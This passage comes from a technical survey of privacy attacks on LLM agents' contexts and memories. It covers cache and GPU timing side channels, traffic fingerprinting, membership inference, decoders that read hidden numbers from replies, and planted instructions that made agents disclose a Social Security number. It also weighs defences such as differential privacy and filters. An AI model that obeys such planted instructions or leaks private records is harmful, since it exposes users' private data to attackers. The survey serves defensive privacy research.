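They also report recovering hidden text in every test. In 30 tests on each model, the attacker knew the template and chose from a short list of values, such as five diseases in a patient profile. In one case, an answer took 98 milliseconds with the right disease and about 1,155 with the wrong ones. Ordinary prefix reuse probably explains that gap, since a wrong guess broke an exact match. In 65 further tests, the attacker recovered ten tokens in a row, but the list of 21 candidates for each token always included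 the true one. The results show that an attacker can use timing to pick the right candidate from a list, but not that the attacker could find it without being given the list.

Their defence makes the server do the same recomputation for right and wrong guesses. It changed the median gap from 104 milliseconds to −9 milliseconds. The researchers consider the signal gone, but a consistent 9-millisecond difference in the other direction might still help an attacker who averages many measurements.

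### A neighbour on the same GPU

The attacker in *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) runs a program on the same GPU as the agent and measures how long that program's small jobs take while the agent works. The cache attackers described so far all have to send requests to the service, but this attacker sends none and reads no replies.

The hidden part of the context was an approval rule in the system prompt. One version told the agent to ask the user before any consequential action, and the other told it to act first. Both had the same number of tokens, and the server had processed the rule before the measurements began, so the agent was handling an identical task in both cases. The computation still differed, for the following reason:

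1. Each token of the task consults the stored keys and values of the rule, which changes the model's internal state.
2. The model was a "mixture of experts", in which that state determines which of many sub-networks process the token.
3. The software ran each chosen sub-network separately, so a different choice took a different amount of time.
4. The GPU switched between the agent's work and the attacker's, so the attacker's own jobs were delayed by different amounts.

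The attack identified the rule with 94.17% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two rules), an advantage of 0.88. Accuracy was still 88.82% on tasks where both rules led to the same decision, so the attack could not have inferred the rule from the output. Fu and colleagues fixed their method in advance and recorded its predictions before looking at the answers, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the results.

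However, the attack was easier because the attacker knew both candidate rules and the exact task, had measured each combination beforehand, and shared the GPU only with the agent. The measurements also roughly tripled the agent's response time, from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator might notice. Measuring less often reduced the slowdown to about 1.5 times but lowered accuracy to 62.5%. In a related test, an observer on a separate partition of the same GPU detected no activity.

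Nobody has shown that this method can distinguish a cardiology appointment from a dental one. The two rules gave opposite instructions about the decision the agent was making, whereas a memory that has little to do with the task might affect the computation much less. Moving the rule from the prompt to a separate program that checked the agent's proposed actions reduced the attack's performance to chance or below. This defense would be harder to apply to a record that the model needs to read.

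### Encrypted traffic

An observer who sees only network packets can infer text from their sizes. Chat services used to send each token separately as the model produced it, and encryption left the token's length visible. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used the sequence of lengths to guess the words. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. If a response repeats a private record, reconstructing the response also exposes the record.

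Some providers responded by adding padding to disguise the lengths. *NetEcho* (2025) reports that Cloudflare pads all its traffic, while OpenAI and others pad only their web chat. API connections, which many agents use, had no padding but carried several tokens in each packet, which defeated the attacks known at the time.

Later attacks use the overall pattern of sizes and times to infer broader facts than whether one record is present. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an attack that inferred the topic of prompts on 28 models. AgentPrint, from *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), identified which agent had produced the traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the best balanced accuracy for identifying the model was 97.7%. Knowing the model could help an attacker choose a decoder for its replies.

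Research agents reveal more because they visit many websites. Jeong and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a user's prompt from the sites an agent visited and the timing of the visits. By their measure of similarity, it recovered over 73% of the prompt's purpose and subject matter. From several sessions by the same user, it inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. Running the agent on one's own computer does not prevent this, because the visits still cross the network. A VPN would hide the sites from a local internet provider, but the VPN company could see them.

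The users in that study were synthetic personas whose traits shaped their questions, so the leak came from the requests, not from memories an agent added. If Nadia asked for a restaurant and her assistant loaded record 2 and searched for low-salt menus, an observer might learn something similar from the sites the assistant visited, but the study did not test this. The study's defences, which included decoy prompts and fewer distinctive websites, made the attacks 29% less effective on average.

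### Whose request used the text

A cache hit points to some customer who shares the cache, "never to a named account", as Sun and colleagues write in *KeyPooling*.

Suppose 20 people, including Nadia, share a cache, and each has a 5% chance of having recently used a particular leaflet on heart disease. The chance that at least one of them did is 64%. If Tom detects a hit with certainty, the probability that Nadia used the leaflet rises only from 5% to about 8% (5/64). If she shared the cache with one other person, it would rise to 51%. Tom would learn more about her from a miss than from a hit among 20 people, if he could be sure that the cache had not discarded the leaflet and that his probe had reached the right server.

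To connect a hit to Nadia, Tom needs something else that singles her out. The text itself might do so if it includes her name and appointment. But he would have to reproduce it exactly, along with everything before it, and that is harder when the text contains such specific details. He might instead know that nobody else was using the service at the time. He can't establish this by probing before and after her assistant runs, because his first probe would put the text in the cache.

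A network observer such as an internet provider knows which household the traffic belongs to but not which records were in the context. Combining traffic with cache hits could be more dangerous than using either alone, because traffic could show when Nadia's assistant was active and a cache hit could show which document somebody used at about that time.

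## What the attacker must know beforehand

Tom could probe a shared cache only if he already had the exact text of the leaflet. Other attacks also depend on what the attacker knows beforehand, such as the wording of a record, the model behind the agent or the phrasing of its system prompt. An insider might know all of this, while Tom has only a rumour and an email address. Researchers have measured how much worse attacks become without some kinds of auxiliary knowledge, but have assumed that the attacker has the other kinds.

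### The record's text

Most membership tests give the attacker the candidate record word for word, which a real attacker would rarely have.

Chen and colleagues tested a weaker attacker who had only a paraphrase of each record, while the store held the original. The table shows the share of stored records that their black-box attack found at a 1% false positive rate.

| Data and memory software | Exact text | Paraphrase |
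|---|---|---|
| PerLTQA, Mem0 | 72% | 58% |
| PerLTQA, MemGPT | 77% | 66% |
| LoCoMo, Mem0 | 45% | 36% |
| LoCoMo, MemGPT | 57% | 39% |
| MSC, Mem0 | 84% | 75% |
| MSC, MemGPT | 91% | 80% |

The AUC fell by no more than 0.02 in any of these tests, so it did not reflect most of the loss. The loss was larger for the white-box attacker, who sees the retrieved memories. On LoCoMo with Mem0, this attacker's true positive rate fell from 88% to 52%. The scoring rule gives a retrieved memory the full score only if it matches the candidate almost verbatim, so a paraphrase scores lower even when the agent has retrieved the right memory. A scoring rule less sensitive to wording might recover some of this loss.

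The effect of paraphrasing on attacks against demonstration examples depends on how the attack uses the text. Kulkarni and colleagues ran each attack with the exact text and with a paraphrase. The table gives the range of AUC across their three datasets when the service used Pythia 1.4B.

| Attack | Paraphrase | Exact text |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat attack | 0.55–0.72 | 0.83–0.98 |
| Answers only, first 5% of the text | 0.54–0.71 | 0.83–0.92 |
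| Answers only, whole text | 0.68–0.86 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Reference model, whole text | 0.85–0.88 | 0.88–0.89 |

The repeat attack checks whether the model continues a passage as the original does, so it needs the original words. In the answers-only attack, having the exact words mainly reduces the number of requests. An attacker with the exact opening words can stop after sending the first 5% of the text, but one with a paraphrase has to send much more. The reference-model attack works about equally well with the exact words or a paraphrase.

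In both studies, the paraphrase still contains every fact in the record. Kulkarni and colleagues' attacker also has the original question and its correct answer. Tom knows much less, since he suspects heart trouble but doesn't know the day, time or type of appointment. Neither study tested an attacker who knows only some of the facts. Chen and colleagues' attacker asks about several details of a record and checks the answers, so an attacker who knows one detail can check only that one.

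The attacker needs no record text to start UMPeek, which infers preferences from the agent's choices, but can't choose what to find out. Tom might learn that Nadia likes mornings and still have no answer to his question about her heart.

### The model behind the agent

Fairoze and colleagues normally trained a separate decoder for each model. To test whether an attacker must know which model an agent uses, they ran every decoder on the replies of all eight models, using two-digit secrets. They measured the uncertainty remaining after decoding, which is 6.64 bits if the decoder has learned nothing.

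A decoder trained on the wrong model can still be useful. On replies from Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder trained on that model left the attacker with 4.2 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among about 18 equally likely numbers. The decoder trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro left 4.9 bits, or about 30 numbers, compared with 100 at the start.

Decoders transferred to some extent among the two Claude models, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4. They learned almost nothing from Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano. Transfer worked better from models that leaked heavily to models that leaked less than in the other direction. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the model could train on several at once, but they did not test this.

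The published results cap the remaining uncertainty at the no-information level, so a decoder that was confidently wrong looks the same as one that had learned nothing, although it would be worse for an attacker who trusted it. The transfer test also covered only numbers. Fairoze and colleagues trained and tested their classifier for user memories only on Claude Opus 4.6, so it is unknown whether it would work on another model's messages.

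A surrogate doesn't have to be as capable as the target. Kulkarni and colleagues' main reference model has 160 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as the smaller models they attacked. Replacing it with a larger one changed the AUC by at most about 0.05, and using the service's own model as the reference gave no consistent benefit. Chen and colleagues tested only one helper model for the attacker, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote the attacker's questions and scored the replies. The agent ran on the same model.

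### The system prompt

An outsider rarely knows how a developer has worded the system prompt. Fairoze and colleagues trained decoders under one secrecy instruction and tested them, without retraining, under four others. The table shows the percentage of digits the decoders got right for two-digit secrets, where random guessing would get 10%.

| Model | Long formal policy | Secret placed last | Training instruction | One short sentence | Memory file |
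|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 47 | 43 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62 | 49 | 42 | 17 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker did not need to know the instruction's wording, since accuracy never fell below 65.6%. On Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy was highest under the formal policy, at 64.3%, but fell to 5.4% under the short sentence and 4.5% with the memory file. The Opus decoder did better under the formal policy than under the instruction it was trained on.

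The scores may be low because the milder prompts made the model leak less, or because the model leaked in a way that the decoder had not learned to read. Fairoze and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their experiment with other numbers in the context supports the second. Decoders that had apparently trained on a similar memory file recovered the whole two-digit number 23% of the time on Opus and 32% on GPT-5.4. The two files were not identical, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an attacker who guessed that an agent keeps secrets in a memory file could train on such files and might succeed where the transferred decoder failed.

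The test used only ten secrets, so a decoder that tends to guess certain digits will score below the 10% expected by chance if those digits are rare among the ten. Scores below 10% therefore do not mean that the replies contained misleading information.

### The secret's format

A decoder for numbers produces a fixed number of digits, so the attacker must know the length of the secret. Fairoze and colleagues also assume that the system prompt marks one value as protected. They did not test an attacker who lacks either advantage. If Tom didn't know whether a code had four or six digits, he could train a decoder for each length, but he would still need a way to choose between their answers.

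The attacker also knew that every number was equally likely. Real codes have more structure; for example, some people use a birthday as a PIN. Knowing this structure would help a decoder, but it would also help someone who guesses without seeing any replies, so the attacker's advantage over that guesser might rise or fall.

For two-digit secrets on the models that leaked, the decoders stopped improving after about 200 to 400 training secrets. This figure is a poor guide to longer secrets, because there are only 100 two-digit numbers and 400 random draws will include about 98% of the possible answers. The most successful attack on four-digit secrets used 50,000 training secrets for each digit. On Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, no amount of training data raised this decoder above chance for two-digit secrets.

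An active attacker who plants instructions does not need a trained decoder. Fairoze and colleagues recovered all nine digits of a Social Security number this way in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They still had to prepare by using reinforcement learning to find effective instructions for each model. On Opus, the number also appeared openly in 69 of the 70 trials, so a filter searching for it could have caught nearly all of them.

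### The cost of preparation, and who can see it

Fairoze and colleagues calculated the cost of collecting training replies by applying list prices on 4 August 2026 to the token counts that providers reported. Their figures exclude the cost of the computers that train the decoders.

| Secret and method | Queries | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, smallest sufficient sample | 4,000 | $25 | $54 | $209 |
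| Four digits, fixed requests | 10,000 | $130 | $250 | $572 |
| Four digits, adaptive follow-ups | 200,000 | $2,596 | $4,994 | $11,441 |
| Eight digits, adaptive follow-ups | 400,000 | $9,162 | $18,146 | $33,374 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro costs the most because it produces about eight hidden reasoning tokens for every visible one, and the provider charges for both. On Opus, the follow-ups nearly doubled recovery of four-digit secrets but cost 20 times as much as fixed requests.

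The attacker sends these training queries to the public model from their own account, so only the model's provider sees them. Tom could prepare for weeks without contacting Nadia's assistant. His later messages would look like ordinary correspondence if the requests he had trained on were ordinary too.

An attacker can also reuse one decoder on many victims. Using the $4,994 decoder against 1,000 people would cost about $5 per person. But the decoder might not stay useful for long. xAI retired both Grok models on 15 May 2026, the month after Fairoze and colleagues collected their main data, and requests for those models now go to other models without notice. An attacker could therefore be using an outdated decoder without knowing it. The study did not test whether decoders still work after a model is updated.

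Attacks that question the agent directly need less preparation, but every request is visible to the service. Chen and colleagues' attack needs five questions per record. Kulkarni and colleagues' attacks can need one request per word of a text, although the attacker can spread these requests over time.

### The retriever

Huang and colleagues distinguish two attackers by what they know about the system. A basic attacker knows only its general purpose, such as answering questions about health records. An advanced attacker may also have worked out whether the retriever matches requests to records by wording or by meaning, and can use that knowledge to write queries that reach different parts of the store. The distinction comes from Wang and colleagues' work on extracting agent memories.

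Huang and colleagues show that the retriever can affect how many records an attacker reaches. The 30 queries to their shopping agent reached 57 of the 200 records when the retriever ranked records by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another), and 43 when it ranked them by the number of shared words. The agent disclosed every record it retrieved in both cases, so the difference came from the retriever. They do not compare the two attackers, but one who knew the ranking rule might have reached more records.

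An attacker who asks about a particular record has less need to know how the retriever works, because the question describes the record and so usually retrieves it. But in Kulkarni and colleagues' reference-model attack, the attacker builds a retrieval index to imitate the service's. The study appears to use the same embedding model for both indexes, so it doesn't show what happens when the models differ.

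Tom can't choose what his emails retrieve without making them look odd. Knowing the retriever would mainly help him judge whether a question about Thursday was likely to load a medical appointment.

### Examples with known answers

To set the threshold for a "yes", most of these attackers need examples for which they already know the answer.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained their attacker's classifier on nine tenths of the labelled scores from their runs with and without each record. For the two datasets with 1,000 queries, that is about 1,800 examples, half of them from records known to be in the pool. An outsider can easily write texts that are not in a private pool, but would rarely know of 900 records that are in it. They did not test how well the attack works with fewer examples.

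The Interrogation Attack's requirement is more realistic because the attacker sets the threshold using only documents known to be absent. But an attacker who wants a 1% false positive rate needs several hundred such documents to estimate the threshold reliably.

Chen and colleagues tested an attacker with a different advantage, a copy of the agent without the target memory. This attacker also saw token probabilities and compared the two agents' replies. With Mem0, at a 1% false positive rate, the comparison found 24% of stored records on PerLTQA and 7% on LoCoMo. Their own grey-box attack found 78% and 56% without a copy. The two attacks score replies differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of the copy, but they show that having one doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

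For Tom, the most important question is whether examples from other people's contexts would help. Fairoze and colleagues trained and tested their memory classifier on the same user's 15 memories, so their attacker knew the text of every memory that could appear. Tom could invent a hundred users, some with heart appointments and some without, generate messages for them and train a classifier on those messages. Whether the classifier would work on Nadia's messages depends on how similarly a heart appointment affects the messages of different people, which the experiment did not measure.

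### How likely the record was to begin with

An attacker also needs a rough prior probability for the candidate, because the meaning of a positive result depends on it. Chen and colleagues' black-box attack on LoCoMo with Mem0 had a true positive rate of 45.2% at a 1% false positive rate. The table gives the precision calculated from these rates. The test measured store membership, so the first column gives the share of the attacker's candidates that are in the store.

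| Candidates in the store | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 3 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |

The same calculation would apply to loaded records if an attack on context inclusion had the same two rates. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 guesses about a person, only one of which is in the store. The attack would flag about ten of the false guesses and probably miss the true one. A stricter threshold would barely help, because at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found an average of only 5.2% of members. For the same 1,000 guesses, only about 5% of its positive results would be correct.

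An attacker with a weaker signal must start with a stronger suspicion to reach the same confidence. Suppose Tom used Fairoze and colleagues' memory classifier at its stricter setting, with a true positive rate of 14.0% and a false positive rate of 2.4%. To be 95% sure after a positive result from one message, he would have to be about 77% sure beforehand.

Prior knowledge, such as a rumour, gives Tom a candidate to test and makes a positive result more believable. If he instead tried every illness and every possible appointment time, each candidate would start with a much lower probability, and most of his positive results would be false.

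### Whether these attacks are a practical threat

In their 2026 critical review, Jebreel and colleagues doubt that membership inference is a serious threat to training data. Some of their objections apply equally to membership inference on an agent's context.

The complaint that attackers know too much applies fairly to the memory classifier, whose attacker knew all 15 memories, and to attacks that rely on hundreds of labelled examples. An attacker who already has a record word for word may also learn little from finding it. But the complaint is weaker for attacks that work with a paraphrase, and UMPeek needs no candidate record at all. Attacks on contexts are also easier to rehearse than attacks on training sets. Imitating a private training set may require training many models, whereas anyone can put invented records into the context of the same public model that the victim's agent uses.

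At the rates above, Chen and colleagues' attack would reach the 95% precision recommended in the review only if at least about 30% of the candidates were in the store. With a paraphrase, the true positive rate falls to 36%, and the required share rises to about 34%. An outsider testing random passages against a large database would fall far short of that share. Someone testing a well-founded rumour against a personal agent might reach it, since a rumour can easily be right one time in three. Tom might also act on less than 95% certainty. A manager who is 80% sure that an employee is ill could quietly pass her over for a project.

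The requirement that an attack reveal more than population statistics applies unchanged to contexts. Experiments that run the same agent with and without the record meet this requirement, because general knowledge about people like Nadia helps equally in both conditions. Tom can't run the agent both ways, so he may mistake the model's usual behavior for Nadia's preferences.

The objection that a match rarely points to one person is weak for personal agents like Nadia's, but it does apply to shared databases and caches.

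### The least knowledge shown to be enough

Most of these tests removed one kind of knowledge and left the others in place. For example, Fairoze and colleagues tested decoders on an unfamiliar model and under an unfamiliar instruction, but not both at once. For each attack, the table lists the least knowledge with which it has worked and the assumptions the researchers did not vary.

| Attack | Least knowledge shown to be enough | Assumed and never varied |
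|---|---|---|
| Questions about a memory, Chen and colleagues | A paraphrase of the record | Every fact in the record; a helper model identical to the agent's |
| Answers-only attack on demonstrations, Kulkarni and colleagues | A paraphrase of the text | The exact question and answer; many labelled examples |
| Reference-model attack on demonstrations, Kulkarni and colleagues | A paraphrase of the text and a much smaller reference model | The prompt format; a similar retriever; many labelled examples |
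| Decoding a hidden number, Fairoze and colleagues | A related model, or the right model with a different secrecy instruction | The secret's length; a value marked as protected |
| Detecting a memory from a message, Fairoze and colleagues | The model, the tasks and all 15 possible memories | All of these |
| Planted instructions, Fairoze and colleagues | The model, and the fact that the agent holds a Social Security number | Both of these |
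| Ordinary follow-up requests, UMPeek | The type of task and the decisions it makes visible | Which decisions to watch |
| Reading ordinary replies, InferPriv | General knowledge | A reader who is looking for private facts |
| Recording an agent's choice, AgentTell | The options on the operator's own page | An option that matches the fact |
| Timing a shared cache | The exact opening text, above a minimum length | The exact wording, which the cache itself requires |

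## Guarantees that limit what any attacker can infer

Even if every attack in that table failed against Nadia's assistant, an operator still wouldn't know how well a better-informed attacker would do. The best possible attacker's advantage depends only on how much the record changes the probabilities of what that attacker observes. A guarantee that limits this change therefore limits every attacker's advantage, whatever the attacker knows.

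### Differential privacy for a context

Two contexts are neighbours if they differ in one record. An agent is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring contexts c and c′, every request and every set A of possible replies,

Pr(reply in A | c) ≤ e^ε × Pr(reply in A | c′).

The condition also holds with c and c′ exchanged. If ε is zero, no record has any effect on the replies, and a larger ε permits a larger effect. The limit on advantage follows in four steps:

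1. Let A be the replies for which the attacker answers "loaded". The definition gives TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR.
2. Applied in the other direction to the replies outside A, it gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR).
3. Adding the two gives 1 + (TPR − FPR) ≤ e^ε × (1 − (TPR − FPR)).
4. Solving for the advantage gives TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

The derivation makes no assumption about the attacker's knowledge or computing power. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that the bound holds even for attackers who choose the candidates and all the other records. The bound also can't be tightened in general. If an assistant mentioned Friday first 73% of the time with the record in its context and 27% of the time without it, ε would be 1 and the advantage would equal the bound, 0.46.

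Earlier bounds were looser. At ε = 1, the original bound from Yeom and colleagues, e^ε − 1, is 1.72, which rules out nothing, and the bound in *That which we call private* (2019), 1 − e^−ε, is 0.63. Many practical methods also allow a small extra probability δ on the right-hand side of the definition, and *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) gives the corresponding bound as (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

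Steps 1 and 2 also limit the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate:

| ε | Highest possible advantage | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 2.5 | 0.85 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | over 99.99% |

When δ = 0, a reply can multiply the odds that the record was loaded by at most e^ε. If Tom thinks there is a one in three chance that record 2 was loaded, a reply with ε = 0.1 can raise this to at most 36%.

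An ordinary assistant has no such guaranteed limit. In the earlier example, Nadia's assistant named Friday first in 50% of replies with record 2 and 30% without it, so its ε is at least ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51. If a model always picks the most probable token, adding one record can change a reply's probability from 0 to 1, and then no finite ε is large enough.

### Several replies and several agents

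Each reply can multiply the likelihood ratio by at most e^ε, so k replies can multiply it by at most e^(kε). This rule, called basic composition, holds even if the attacker reads each reply before choosing the next request. At ε = 0.1 per reply, 25 replies have a total ε of 2.5, which raises the limit on Tom's advantage from 0.05 to about 0.85.

The rule is pessimistic because it assumes that every reply gives the strongest permitted evidence in the same direction. If the assistant names Friday first 52.5% of the time with record 2 and 47.5% without it, each reply uses the full allowance of 0.1. The best attacker's advantage is then about 0.20 after 25 independent replies and reaches 0.89 after around 1,000. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, note that designers therefore use tighter accounting methods and convert the total to ε and δ at the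 end.

Leaks can also build up when one agent hands its work to the next. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure leakage as mutual information, the average amount an output reveals about the secrets. If each of N agents reveals at most ε about its own secrets, their upper limit for the final output is (2^N − 1)ε, which is 7ε for three agents and 31ε for five. The limit assumes that the agents' secrets are independent, but the leakage they measured also grew with the length of the chain.

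### When one record pushes out another

The definition compares contexts, but Nadia may care more about what happens if a record is missing from her store. Retrieval would then load another record in its place, so the context would lose one record and gain another.

Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, require that replacing one record in the store remove at most one element from the retrieved set and add at most one. Exhaustive search meets this condition. They leave faster, approximate indexes to future work.

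The guarantee for swapping one record for another depends on the definition of neighbours. If neighbours differ by adding or removing one record, a swap takes two steps and ε doubles. At ε = 0.1, this raises the limit on the attacker's advantage from 0.05 to 0.10. If neighbours differ by replacing one record, a swap takes one step and ε stays the same. Two systems with the same stated ε may therefore offer different protection.

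In *Private-RAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how to answer many questions from one private database. When they added up the privacy loss from 100 questions, the total ε had to exceed 1,000 for the answers to be useful. They instead gave each document its own privacy budget. A question uses some of a document's budget only if the document's relevance score for that question exceeds a threshold, and once the budget runs out, the software stops retrieving the document. In one version the threshold is fixed, so whether a question uses a document's budget depends only on that document's score. Under plain top-k retrieval, removing one document could let another into the top k, use up the second document's budget and so affect later replies.

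With a total ε of 10 and each document limited to one question, the system usually answered better than the same model without documents. It also reduced the AUC of the Interrogation Attack on medical questions from about 0.6 to about 0.5. But ε = 10 only limits an attacker's advantage to 0.9999, which rules out almost nothing, so the evidence of protection comes from the failure of one attack that was already weak on this system.

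A strict budget would also make Nadia's assistant unreliable. It might account for the appointment when replying to Tom, then offer that hour to the next colleague because the record's budget had run out. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers, which uses no more of the budget because anything computed only from a private answer reveals no more about the records than that answer did.

### One fact in several records

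A guarantee for a single record protects a fact less well when several records reveal it. If Nadia's store also held a prescription and a note about a low-salt diet, hiding her heart condition would require hiding the effect of all three records. With ε = 0.1 per record, the combined ε is 0.3 and the limit on advantage is 0.15. An operator can avoid this by treating all records about one condition, or one person, as a single unit, but must then add more noise.

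A limit on inference also doesn't prevent disclosure. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani divided a private collection of text into 128 overlapping subsets and adapted a small language model to each. One subset, chosen at random, was the secret, and the system added noise only where the models disagreed about the next token. Even after a million tokens, an attacker's success at inferring membership was limited to 51.08%, against 50% for guessing. Yet the system still produced a test string that some of the models had memorised, at about the same rate whether or not the secret subset's model was one of them. An attacker could therefore read the string while learning almost nothing about membership from it. The private text in this study was in the models' weights, but an agent could similarly disclose a diagnosis that several of Nadia's records repeat without revealing which of them it had loaded.

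### Splitting the records and adding noise

Most private methods for contexts reduce the influence of each record in three steps:

1. The software divides the records among several prompts, so that each record appears in only one.
2. The model answers the request once for each prompt.
3. The software combines the answers and adds random noise before releasing a result.

If the answers are votes for a label, one record can change only one vote, and the noise makes that change hard to detect. But the noise can overwhelm the votes. Koskela and colleagues used ten prompts, and at ε = 0.5 the scale of the noise was also about ten. Accuracy on one of their two classification tasks fell noticeably as ε approached that level. They point out that more prompts would help, but this requires more relevant records.

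Kulkarni and colleagues tested a version without noise. Their service puts different demonstrations in each of m prompts, finds the most frequent words in the m answers, and asks the model for a final answer based on those words. In one test on Gemma 2B, using five prompts lowered the AUC of the answers-only attack from 0.87 to 0.54 and its true positive rate at 1% FPR from 11% to 3%. On Pythia 1.4B, the AUC fell by a similar amount, but the true positive rate was 9% without the defence and between 7% and 13% with it. The Pythia result is uncertain because the study lists identical figures for two datasets.

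This defence sets no limit on what an attacker can infer, because one record can still decide a close vote and change the final answer every time. It also requires m + 1 model calls and loads m times as many private records, though each has less influence.

TabPATE, a method by Wahdany and colleagues, uses the whole privacy budget in advance instead of using some for every answer. It splits the private table among several copies of the model and generates artificial rows using only the permitted range of each column. The copies vote on a label for each artificial row, and TabPATE adds noise and releases the label only if they agree strongly enough. The artificial table then replaces the private one, so later predictions cause no further privacy loss.

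With TabPATE, average balanced accuracy on five datasets fell from 76.7% without protection to 71.2% at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1. Guessing would score 50%, and a noisy vote on every request scored 61.3% at ε = 10. It is unclear how much accuracy TabPATE loses, because the study's results for the individual datasets average 64.5% at ε = 10 and 62.0% at ε = 1, which don't match the reported averages. On German credit data, the strongest passive attack found 10.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate without protection, and TabPATE reduced it to near chance at both settings.

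Free text is harder to protect than labels. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a ten-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰ possible forms, and that adding noise at every token would quickly make the answer useless. Its method puts one retrieved document in each prompt and counts how many answers contain each word. It then releases the most common words if their counts exceed the next word's by more than two, because one changed document can lower one count by one and raise another by one. The method also adds noise to this test. The model then writes the final answer from the question and the released words, or from the question alone if the gap is too small.

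This works for factual questions that several documents can answer in a few words. Personal agents are a poor fit for these methods because the fact that matters is often in a single record. For example, Nadia's store has only one record of her appointment. If the software split her records among several prompts, only one prompt would contain the Thursday conflict, and the vote would discard it by design.

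### Testing a guarantee with planted records

A proof can contain an error, and software may not implement it correctly. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, audit private methods by planting a distinctive record, such as a random string, in half of the runs. They send a request designed to make the outputs differ, then guess from each output whether the record was present. If a fraction a of the guesses is correct, the bound on advantage implies that

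ε ≥ ln(a / (1 − a)).

An attack accuracy of 90% implies an ε of at least 2.2. A system's claim of ε = 1 is false if an audit reliably exceeds 73% accuracy.

With 100 trials, the number used to compare several versions of the attack, a measured accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the corresponding ε could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5.

Choi and colleagues audited noisy voting on three large models and, on two of them, a method that adds noise to the average embedding of several replies. The audit's accuracy closely followed the theoretical ε for both methods, which suggests that the proven bounds are not far above the actual risk. With noisy voting, adding private examples at ε = 1 improved the answers sharply, but raising ε further added little. With the embedding method, usefulness rose with ε but stayed well below that of the unprotected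 system.

An audit that finds no leak is weaker evidence. The same attacks did poorly on smaller models, perhaps because those models couldn't follow the auditors' requests. They also did worse when the request did not include the planted text. The audits covered only single exchanges, so they did not test how leakage builds up over a conversation.

### Measuring a context's influence on one reply

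An operator can also measure how much a record affected a particular reply. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, define the context influence of a passage on one token as

|ln Pr(token | context) − ln Pr(token | context without the passage)|.

Context influence measures how much loading a record changes the log probability of each token in the reply, added up over all the tokens. If the model writes "Friday" with probability 0.5 when record 2 is loaded and 0.3 when it isn't, the influence on that token is ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.51. Differential privacy limits this quantity for every possible context and output, but context influence measures it only for one output the model produced, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the next reply's score will be low.

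The measure distinguishes between what the model took from its context and what it already knew. Flemings and colleagues compared two models of equal size on medical questions. Only one had been trained on medical abstracts like those in the context. That model copied from the context slightly more often, in 54 of 1,000 replies against 47, so a search for copied text would have ranked it as the more influenced of the two. But its average influence score was lower, at 38.8 against 45.7.

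Flemings and colleagues reduced a news article's influence on Llama 3 8B's summaries by mixing equal parts of the model's predictions with and without the article. Average influence fell from 64.6 to 16.0, and the number of summaries that took at least half their tokens directly from the article fell from 285 to 8 in 1,000. But the summaries also got worse, and their score for overlap with a reference summary fell from 17.4 to 10.3. A single memory would probably have less influence than a whole article. Total influence can also overstate the evidence in a reply, because effects in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

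### Why filters and instructions set no limit

Filtering replies or instructing the model to protect privacy doesn't limit how far a record can shift the probabilities of the model's replies. A filter that examines each reply separately can't detect such a shift.

Choi and colleagues showed this with two levels of privacy instruction and a GPT-5 filter that looked for leaks. The filter stopped an attack that tried to make the model recite its context, but the audit attack still detected the planted record almost perfectly because it needed only a measurable difference between outputs. In the other studies, two filters only partly reduced what UMPeek recovered, and some secrecy instructions increased leakage, perhaps through suppression.

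A filter can even give the attacker a new signal. If it searches replies for words from Nadia's medical records, it blocks replies mentioning a cardiologist only when her records mention one, and Tom may notice the refusal or the delay. A filter that uses only the reply and fixed public rules can't increase the attacker's advantage in this way, because its decision adds no information about the records beyond what the reply contains.

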